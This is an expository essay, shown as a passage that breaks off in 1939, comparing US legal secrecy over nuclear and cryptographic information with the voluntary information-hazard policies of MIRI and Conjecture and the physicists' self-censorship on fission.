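# How state secrecy over nuclear weapons and cryptography differs from AI safety's information-hazard norms

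## Secrecy by law and secrecy by agreement

Governments try to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading by law. An official declares information secret, the state decides who may see it, and anyone who passes it on risks prison. Scientists have also tried to do this by agreement, withholding their own results because they feared how others would use them. In AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, some researchers now withhold ideas that they think could speed up the development of dangerous AI, although no law requires them to.

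Both defenders and critics of AI safety's information-hazard norms cite the physicists of the atomic bomb and the long secrecy around codes and ciphers. That history includes secrecy by law and secrecy by agreement, sometimes involving the same people within a year or two, so an argument about "nuclear secrecy" may be about a law enforced with prison terms or a promise between colleagues. The cases differ in who could declare something secret, whom the rule bound, who could object and when the secrecy ended. The legal system is more elaborate, and understanding its parts makes an informal norm easier to judge.

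### Classification by executive order

Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret, with rules on who may see it and penalties for disclosure. In the United States, most of it rests on presidential orders rather than an act of Congress. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in that statute's legislative history suggests that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. Later presidents rewrote the scheme several times. Barack Obama signed the current version, Executive Order 13526, on December 29, 2009, and the full text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President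 of the United States* (2025) still took that order as its legal basis.

Only original classification authorities can start the process. Under the order, these are the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing. They may classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it, and only if it falls into one of eight subject categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and weapons of mass destruction. They must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The classification level depends on the severity of that damage, with "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

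Several of the order's clauses limit secrecy. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it, and one who is unsure of the level must choose the lower. Nobody may use classification to hide a crime, prevent embarrassment to an agency or restrain competition. Basic scientific research may not be classified unless it clearly relates to national security. These clauses are instructions to officials, however, and the order itself creates no right that a citizen could enforce in court.

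Once an official has classified material, a clerk or engineer who copies or summarises it must carry the markings over to the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. An official may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, official permission granted after a background check, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Even then, the person may see only what the job requires, a rule known as need to know. A physicist who reviewed Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy for Inference (2021) described living under this rule in the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with a Q clearance, the highest level. For the first days, nobody told the physicist anything, including what to work on. At the Nevada test site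 that August, the physicist heard what sounded like a vacuum pump on a tower that held a nuclear device, wondered what it was for, and did not ask.

Compartmentalisation applies need to know across a whole organisation, dividing secrets among groups so that no group sees all of them. Wartime Los Alamos did this with coloured badges. Guards with yellow badges were allowed to walk through the technical areas but not to learn any classified information, while technicians and secretaries with red badges might know a great deal about their own task but nothing beyond it.

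The order itself sets only penalties that an employer could impose: reprimand, suspension without pay, removal and loss of access. Government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees can face them for disclosing classified information without authorization, and an official can also face them for knowingly classifying something in breach of the order. Separate criminal statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, provide for prison sentences.

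Under the order, authorised holders of classified information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believe is wrong. Agencies must protect them from retribution and give them access to review by an impartial official or panel. A holder who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, on which the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor each have a seat. If the agency loses there, it can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Outsiders have more limited recourse. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that any U.S. person can ask the agency that created a secret to declassify it, and under the order a refusal can be appealed to the same panel.

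The official who classifies information must also set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. At 25 years, records of permanent historical value become public automatically, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt information that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or would impair American cryptologic systems, so the two subjects that AI researchers most often cite can stay secret longer. At 50 years, the standing exemptions narrow to the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Information that leaks to a newspaper remains classified until an official releases it.

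### Nuclear information: secret from its creation

Everything above depends on a government official's decision about information the government holds, but nuclear weapons information is restricted by statute. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The first draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, tried to leave basic science free and control only the related technical information, but nobody could find a workable line between the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada broke while Congress was deliberating, and the final Act controlled nearly everything.

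The Act controls what it calls Restricted Data. The 1954 definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has released. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has looked at it. Lawyers call this "born secret" or "born classified". In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson contrast it with ordinary government secrets, which are unclassified until someone acts to classify them.

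It follows that a private citizen could produce Restricted Data by working out a weapon design from library books. Quist observes that, without a clearance, the citizen might then have no right to possess the result. The Act forbids passing the idea to unauthorised people, but not having it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses such data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison, and until 1969 could face death. If the person only had reason to believe the data would have either effect, the maximum is ten years.

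The 1954 Act kept this structure but made data easier to release, because Congress wanted a civilian nuclear power industry and President Eisenhower wanted to share reactor technology with friendly nations. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. The 1954 test, still in the U.S. Code, is whether publication carries "undue risk", which allows for some risk. The same part of the statute describes the free interchange of ideas and criticism as essential to scientific and industrial progress, so Congress evidently thought secrecy had drawbacks even for nuclear data.

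Present-day regulations soften the "born secret" rule further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's role, may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally makes the decision in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but need not say what it concerns. It first used this procedure in June 2001, for a laser process for separating isotopes. Basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is presumptively unclassified. But Restricted Data status does not expire automatically, and people with access to the data must not comment on the accuracy of similar information that appears in print. It is not obvious how the written-decision rule fits with the statute. Quist,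 discussing the 1998 version of the regulations, pointed out that the Act itself makes the data secret and leaves officials only the power to release it.

The government has seldom needed a court to enforce any of this against private people. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they stopped. Because a criminal statute backed the Commission's requests, these cases shouldn't be counted as evidence of what scientists do when left to themselves. The only private party that refused and ended up in court was *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned in 1979 to explain how a hydrogen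 bomb works. The government won a preliminary injunction, then dropped the case when another publication printed essentially the same information.

An AI company could in principle fall under the same Act. Zhang and Henderson argue that a language model that produced instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources. They also argue that a model with openly downloadable weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) might be "born secret". Their argument applies only to nuclear content, and American law has no equivalent category for an idea about how to train a more powerful AI system.

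### Cryptography: a closed government world and a mostly open academic one

Congress never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Inside the government, secrecy about cryptography was as strict as in any other field. Executive Order 13526 lists cryptology among the subjects that can be classified, and the Secretary of Defense sets special procedures for requests to declassify it. A separate criminal statute provides up to ten years in prison for disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence. But these rules concern the government's own information. When university researchers began to publish serious work on encryption in the 1970s, the classification system did not cover a professor who had no government contract and no access to secrets, even if the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking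 and codemaking service, disliked the paper.

Instead, the government had legal tools designed for other purposes. Until 1996 the arms-export rules listed most encryption products as munitions, so exporting them or the related technical data required a licence. For years, people disputed whether presenting a paper at an open conference with foreigners in the audience counted as an export.

The other tool was the patent secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows the defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the government can renew it. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation,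 but an inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent claim and face up to two years in prison. The Act resembles the treatment of Restricted Data in that it covers private inventions in which the government has no stake. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device. The government withdrew it within weeks, after public protest.

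A secrecy order can reach only an inventor who applies for a patent, so it does not cover an academic who sends the mathematics straight to a journal. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, group cryptography with nuclear security and biosecurity as fields of greater secrecy and caution than computer security. That is a fair description of government cryptography, but it fits the academic field less well, and anyone who cites "cryptographic secrecy" as a precedent should say which one they mean.

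### AI safety and the information hazard

The AI safety community has no membership list. In one published estimate, Stephen McAleese counted about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, a little over half of them in technical research. They work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Redwood Research and METR, at companies such as Conjecture in London, in universities, and on the safety teams of large AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the debate about what to publish takes place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The community has no common rule on publication. MIRI and Conjecture wrote explicit secrecy policies, while elsewhere the norm may be just to ask a colleague whether a draft looks safe to post.

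The vocabulary of information hazards comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods and propaganda, however harmful they are.

The definition covers two largely unrelated problems. Some information harms the person who learns it. A patient may be worse off for learning of an incurable disease, and a reader for learning the end of a novel. Internet forums sometimes use "infohazard" in this sense. Other information, such as a bomb design, does not harm the person who learns it but gives that person, or someone who later receives it, the means to harm others. Nuclear and cryptographic secrecy have always concerned this second kind of information, as do the AI safety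 norms that appeal to them.

Bostrom's typology also separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a weapon, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to start working on it. AI safety norms mostly concern ideas, typically capabilities insights, which make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to train rather than safer.

A state that classifies a weapon design generally has an adversary in mind, but in AI safety it is less settled who would do the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe built their analysis around deliberate misuse. Their leading example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. In an appendix they add that much the same reasoning applies to people who cause harm unintentionally by using research carelessly.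 Many AI safety researchers worry most about this unintentional harm. The person they would rather not inform may be a competent, well-meaning engineer at a rival laboratory, who may also read the same forums and attend the same conferences.

Under a norm of this sort, a researcher may also reason that someone else will publish the idea anyway. A statute addresses this problem by binding everyone it covers. Shevlane and Dafoe can only advise researchers to set that thought aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

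### Restraint before any law applied

The phrase "nuclear secrecy" tends to obscure a period of voluntary self-censorship, when scientists agreed among themselves to withhold results without legal compulsion. Physicists in the United States did this with papers on uranium fission in 1940, more than a year before the country entered the war and six years before the first Atomic Energy Act. From June of that year, a committee under the National Research Council, a body of civilian scientists, read such papers before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them eventually under their original dates, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Quist stresses that the scientists acted without the government's urging or participation.

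This episode is much closer in legal form to the AI safety norms than anything in Executive Order 13526 is, though its subject matter belongs with Restricted Data. The table below gives it its own column, which describes the arrangement of 1940. In the table, "Order" refers to Executive Order 13526 and "Act" to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

| | State classification | Voluntary scientific restraint | AI safety norms |
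|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Order: the President and officials with delegated power. Act: Congress | Agreement among scientists and journal editors; a National Research Council committee | An organisation's policy or a researcher's own judgement |
| Persons bound | Order: government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees. Act: anyone who holds Restricted Data, including a private author | Scientists and editors who agreed to take part | Employees, and outsiders who accept a confidence |
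| Scope | Order: information that the government owns, produces or controls, in eight categories. Act: data on atomic weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | Papers on nuclear fission | Information that could help someone cause harm, usually capabilities insights |
| Sanction | Reprimand, suspension, removal or loss of access; prison under criminal statutes, up to life for Restricted Data | No legal penalty | Loss of reputation or employment; a contract claim where a nondisclosure agreement exists |
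| Review | Order: the agency, then an interagency appeals panel. Act: the Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for some military data | A committee of fellow scientists | Colleagues or managers; no appeals body for the field |
| Expiry | Order: a set date or event, usually within 25 years, with exemptions. Act: no automatic date | Eventual publication under the original date | No common rule |
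| Hazardous material | Plutonium and enriched uranium for nuclear weapons; none for cryptography | Uranium, and later plutonium | No fissile material; AI systems run on computing chips and trained model weights |

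## What MIRI and Conjecture asked researchers to keep secret

MIRI and Conjecture both work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. MIRI published a one-sentence secrecy rule and explained its reasons in several thousand words. Conjecture published a detailed set of rules, including advice about romantic partners.

### MIRI's rule

MIRI was withholding some of its work before it announced the policy it became known for. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it said it would keep a new, exploratory line of research private at least until late that year. Its staff had recently raised their estimate of the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, before 2035. They did not know whether the new research might help people building AGI as well as those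 working on safety, and they did not want to shorten the time left for alignment research, even slightly. They also wanted to spare researchers from weighing the dangers of each new result. A footnote recommended that research groups in general, including small ones and those working on safety, keep a result private if they are unsure enough about whether it could hasten AGI, unless they have strong reasons to publish.

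On Thanksgiving 2018 MIRI extended this to most of its research. Nate Soares, then executive director, signed the announcement, which other staff helped write. Under the policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". The usual reason to release a result would be a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step useful, if only because it would give the field data about its consequences.

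At MIRI, secrecy was the default and each release needed a justification, whereas American officials must justify classifying information and leave it unclassified when in doubt. MIRI's published policy also has no secrecy levels, expiry date or named reviewer. It did allow exceptions, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agreed with the institute that he would continue to publish by default.

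The first of MIRI's five reasons was that its staff considered AGI a likely cause of catastrophe and wanted to make as much progress as they could before anyone built it.

MIRI also thought that outsiders would get little from its work in its current state. It described its aim as "deconfusion", getting to the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares compared this to the history of electromagnetism, in which Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on phenomena he understood intuitively but could not formalise, and James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to a few equations. Scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and MIRI thought its own research was still at the notebook stage. Engineers had no practical use even for a finished result such as logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities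 to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

The third reason was focus. Researchers who do not have to explain or defend their intuitions to a wide audience can spend that time on research. Soares compared this to the "stealth mode" in which some start-ups work.

Only the remaining two reasons concern danger. MIRI's staff feared that their work might lead to capabilities insights, and had noticed that they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. They also found it better to check for danger before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague, even when the fear turned out to be "paranoid or silly". MIRI's policy is therefore only partly an infohazard norm, since a small team that was short of time and disliked writing papers could have adopted much of it without believing that its ideas were dangerous.

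The evidence that secrecy helped researchers think more freely came from their own reports. Soares wrote that many of them, Soares included, would "flinch away" from an idea if they had not yet worked out what it might do for AI capabilities. MIRI then tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process and the active support of all present. Researchers said that their brainstorming went further there. This is plausible, but MIRI did not report measuring their output or comparing it with that of open sessions. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, later gave a much less favourable account of the institute's secrecy.

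### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI used two examples from mathematics to explain why it could not simply publish the safe results and withhold the rest.

MIRI's example of a safe idea is interval arithmetic. An ordinary program takes the square root of one number and returns one number, with a small rounding error. A program that uses interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the answer, so if it is given 4 and 9, it returns 2 and 3. Devising this method took careful thought about rounding errors, and it guarantees that the error is no larger than users assume. But it does not make any computation faster, so it would not speed up a company racing to build AGI. MIRI argued that if alignment research produces ideas like this, researchers should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers adopt them.

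Probability theory is harder to classify. It does not by itself enable anyone to sort pictures of cats from other pictures, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. The seventeenth-century mathematicians who worked out the odds in games of chance could not have foreseen these uses.

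MIRI thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either example, and that nobody could tell which when it was discovered. The consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear. Soares concluded that the institute should be conservative and accept "potentially very long delays". He pointed out that the argument is weaker if AGI is close, because basic theory would then have little time to affect how companies build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that would be safe only if AGI arrived soon.

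This reasoning explains how the same research could be useless to outsiders today and dangerous later, two claims that seem contradictory. But almost any deep result in mathematics might eventually contribute to AI, so the argument applies very broadly, and it includes no test for when a delay has lasted long enough. In the example of probability theory, open publication eventually led to uses in machine learning, but also in medicine and insurance.

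MIRI expected to make better decisions about release in the future, when it would know more about where its ideas led. It also wanted to be able to choose whether to share a finding with the public, with other closed safety groups, or only with groups it considered security-minded and committed to the common good. Soares acknowledged that delaying a result gives others less time to build on it and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it independently.

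### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI also listed the policy's drawbacks. It would be harder to attract and assess new researchers, because both sides learn whether they work well together by trying it, and there would be less work to share. Visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere would see less of the work, so they could offer fewer ideas and corrections. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Other researchers would miss useful insights, and secrecy would create social awkwardness and administrative work.

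Soares called these drawbacks substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less scarce, and the institute no longer saw public outreach as its main strength. It hoped to make up some of the loss in recruitment through workshops for computer scientists, summer fellowships and internships. Soares was not very worried about failing to help other researchers, since most had shown little interest in MIRI's ideas, but conceded "a real cost" to the few outsiders working on the same problems. Soares expected that the other drawbacks would probably be felt in full.

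MIRI's accounts show no obvious financial cost from secrecy. It planned to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, and its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) estimated its 2020 spending at slightly more than $7.4 million. But about two-thirds of its support in 2020 came from a single funder, Open Philanthropy. A large funder can ask questions that a small donor cannot, so these figures may not show much about how secrecy affects ordinary fundraising. Financial accounts also would not show what criticism MIRI missed by keeping its work secret.

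### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture started in March 2022 and published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on July 29, 2022. The policy applies to employees, interns and collaborators, and covers only information that could directly advance the capabilities of AGI. Conjecture expected to come across such information because research on making AI systems safe can also reveal how to make them more powerful. It published the rules so that others could hold it to them, and hoped that organisations with similar rules would find it easier to trust one another with secrets.

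Conjecture gives five examples of what employees should presume to be hazardous. The first three are code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such techniques. Under the other two, employees must not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training, or even that it is interested in using one. The company reasons that its interest would draw attention to the technique. This resembles the ban on commenting on printed information that is close to Restricted Data, because in both cases the information is already public and the secret is what an insider thinks of it.

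Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Rules for sharing | Moving to a more open level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, who may include outsiders | Current members can object to a new person, and the coordinator has the final word | To private: every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as the company's staff or another alignment organisation | The sharer discusses the hazards with the recipient and tells colleagues; nobody may put the information in a paper or on a forum | To public: every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outside advisers |
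| Public | Anyone | Discretion | Not applicable; Conjecture assumes that anything public stays public |

Each secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document, which lists who knows about the project and which details they may discuss more widely. For a secret project, everyone who knows the secret must agree in writing to which details those are. Conjecture admits that the list is a minor security risk but considers it necessary for coordination. Apart from this document, employees should share secret and private information by word of mouth and avoid writing it down where possible.

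An "appointed infohazard coordinator" has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, with a line of successors if Leahy was unavailable. The coordinator and the project's leader choose its level of secrecy when it begins. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. The company wanted any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" to start as secret by default. "Conceivably" is a very low bar for a company that trains and experiments on large language models, so the coordinator's judgement about what to open up later matters more than the initial decision.

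Within the company, Conjecture shares secrets only with employees who need to know them, because it reasoned that a secret shared with the whole staff would leak. Employees may say only that they work on secret projects, and ideally colleagues who do not need to know should not even learn how many such projects exist. Employees who are asked directly should be honest that a policy prevents them from answering, but the accompanying advice is to avoid hinting at secrets in the first place and to talk about other work.

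The policy includes worked examples. In one, an employee is at an informal gathering of alignment researchers when someone describes an excellent idea related to the employee's secret project. Even though the two might not meet again, the employee must not discuss the project, because Conjecture deliberately makes it slow to add a person to a secret. The employee can, however, find out how far the other person has got. Someone who lets a secret slip should tell the project leader and coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. Employees should not confide in a partner, because every colleague on the project would then have to trust that partner too.

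Conjecture recognised that secret work could be lonely. Its staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised with one another and talked about work. The company said it would consider making sure everyone had some work that wasn't secret, and perhaps giving a project a trusted confidant who knew its outline but not its technical details. It treated distress partly as a security problem, because a stressed or isolated person is more likely to reveal secrets. It also said it should lean towards not employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

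Conjecture's employees and interns sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy. Anyone who intentionally breaks it, including a senior executive, faces immediate dismissal. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional and must explain the decision to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy were accused, the next person in line would judge the case, possibly with outside help. Conjecture is more lenient about honest mistakes, and promised to be especially so in the first months, so that people would report them. Outside the company, it relied on reputation because it believed alignment was still a small enough field for a known leaker to suffer lasting damage.

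### How closely this resembles classification

Conjecture's policy uses many of the same measures as state secrecy, including secrecy levels, need-to-know access, compartmentalisation and dismissal for leakers. The policy also excludes risks to Conjecture's reputation and public relations, much as Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

American levels, though, reflect the damage that disclosure could do, while Conjecture's levels specify who may know, so a mildly useful trick and a major discovery could both be "secret" and get the same treatment. Conjecture also has no equivalent of a clearance, and no criminal law enforces its rules.

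A Conjecture employee who thinks something should not be secret can propose changing its level, but any colleague on the project can block the change, and the policy provides no appeal. A government official can appeal to an interagency panel. Because everyone who knows a secret has a veto, each person added to the access list makes the secret harder to release. Secrets have no set expiry date, though Conjecture planned to review the policy and the access lists every quarter. Conjecture thought AGI was not many years away, which may be why it paid little attention to when secrecy should end.

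The trusted outsiders who were to vote on publication might have provided some independent review. Conjecture was still recruiting them when it posted the policy. It named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it might ask. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version on the company's own website, keeps the requirement to consult trusted outsiders but doesn't name any.

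The rules also differ in whom they are meant to stop. Conjecture wrote that its policy was meant to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones, and not to resist spies, and it left information security to other policies. The policy would typically fail because a researcher talked too freely at a conference. The history of atomic espionage is therefore a poor test of whether these rules do what Conjecture wanted, though it may help show whether such rules are enough.

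### What became of the two policies

A year after its announcement, MIRI was still explaining to donors why most of its work was not public. Soares had been most excited about an undisclosed research project to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than standard machine learning methods. In December 2020 Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", and neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame. MIRI said part of the problem was that the work had gone too slowly for the time its leaders thought was left.

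One of MIRI's main arguments for the policy was that it would bring "a significant net speed-up". The failure does not show that secrecy slowed the project down, since ambitious research often fails when done openly too. But if the theory was flawed, secrecy meant that few outsiders could notice. Whether MIRI was right to keep the work secret is a separate question that depends on what others would have done with it.

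In 2020, MIRI also kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default, and it warned that its published work was not representative of the whole. The public work included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

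MIRI then moved away from the research that the policy had protected. In 2018 it had said that it was "simply and only" trying to make research progress and would leave persuasion to others. It began to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards communications and governance in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. By the end of 2024, MIRI was hiring communications specialists and preparing a book. It continued to support some alignment research, but the secrecy rule mattered much less now that its main work was public communication.

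Conjecture reviewed its own record sooner, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), and judged that most of its efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. It decided to publish faster and with less polish, partly to get more criticism. Conversations with other researchers had convinced it that the field had many short experiments and much unpublished work that people ought to share. It made an exception for hazardous information, which the policy would still restrict. This approach depended heavily on Conjecture's ability to tell its ordinary work from anything that might advance capabilities, an ability that MIRI had doubted in its own case.

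Conjecture had also hoped that others would copy its rules. By November 2022, many people and organisations had expressed support, but Conjecture knew of no other organisation that had publicly committed to a similar policy and only one that had adopted one privately. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable AI systems and showed no sign of slowing down. This count of adopters is too old to describe the field in 2026. It was probably incomplete at the time too, because an organisation that follows Conjecture's advice not to draw attention to its secrets has little reason to announce that it keeps any.

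## The case that the physicists' secrecy of 1939 and 1940 is a fair precedent

Defenders of policies like MIRI's and Conjecture's can appeal to the few physicists who tried to keep results about uranium out of print in 1939 and 1940. This is a closer comparison than the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the atomic bomb, or the Atomic Energy Act that followed it. Defenders can use both of the physicists' attempts. Several governments took up nuclear research soon after the first attempt failed, and the second largely succeeded, which shows that scientists can organise secrecy for themselves.

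### Szilard's proposal

The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the story from the participants' papers and from interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, February 1976). It starts in 1933, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped from Nazi Germany to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron struck the nucleus of an atom and made it emit two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply and release enormous energy. Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

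In 1935 Szilard wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results from dangerous research only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science.

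The people who doubted Szilard in 1935 were right about the physics, because the mechanisms he was considering would not have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace this in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. No experiment supported Szilard's speculations, and Wellerstein thought that people who took him for a crank at the time were perhaps right. So the events of 1935 don't show that scientists should defer to whoever raises an alarm first. But Szilard's early thinking did leave him better prepared than anyone else when fission was discovered.

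### The failure of 1939

That piece was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, heard about it in January and took his worries to Columbia University, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist. Fermi responded "Nuts!" to the idea of keeping fission work secret. As Szilard later told it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real. AI safety researchers who withhold an idea because it has a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe are reasoning as Szilard did.

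On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was studying fission in Paris with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. He warned that if fission released neutrons, it might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. But he asked for nothing definite, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy. The French waited several weeks for a cable, but none came. In mid-March they reported in Nature that fission does release neutrons.

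The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing independently. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal for a delay.

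When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought that the French would eventually have to join the silence, because otherwise the Americans would see Joliot's results without sharing their own. The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

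While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends drew up a scheme. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled it to Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that they could do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted both that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep it secret, but agreed to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed too, and the organisers brought in John Tate, who edited the Physical Review and saw nearly every important physics paper in the country.

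The French were the main group still missing. Weart gives several reasons for their refusal:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it.
- If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb.
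- They expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

An error by Science Service, an American news agency, made matters worse. It had reported on February 24 that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons coming from uranium, and it later described the French discovery as a confirmation. The Carnegie physicists had seen only a few delayed neutrons, a side effect that could not sustain a chain reaction. But to the French, the Americans already seemed to be giving away the secret they wanted the French to keep. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and on April 7 Joliot cabled that they should publish.

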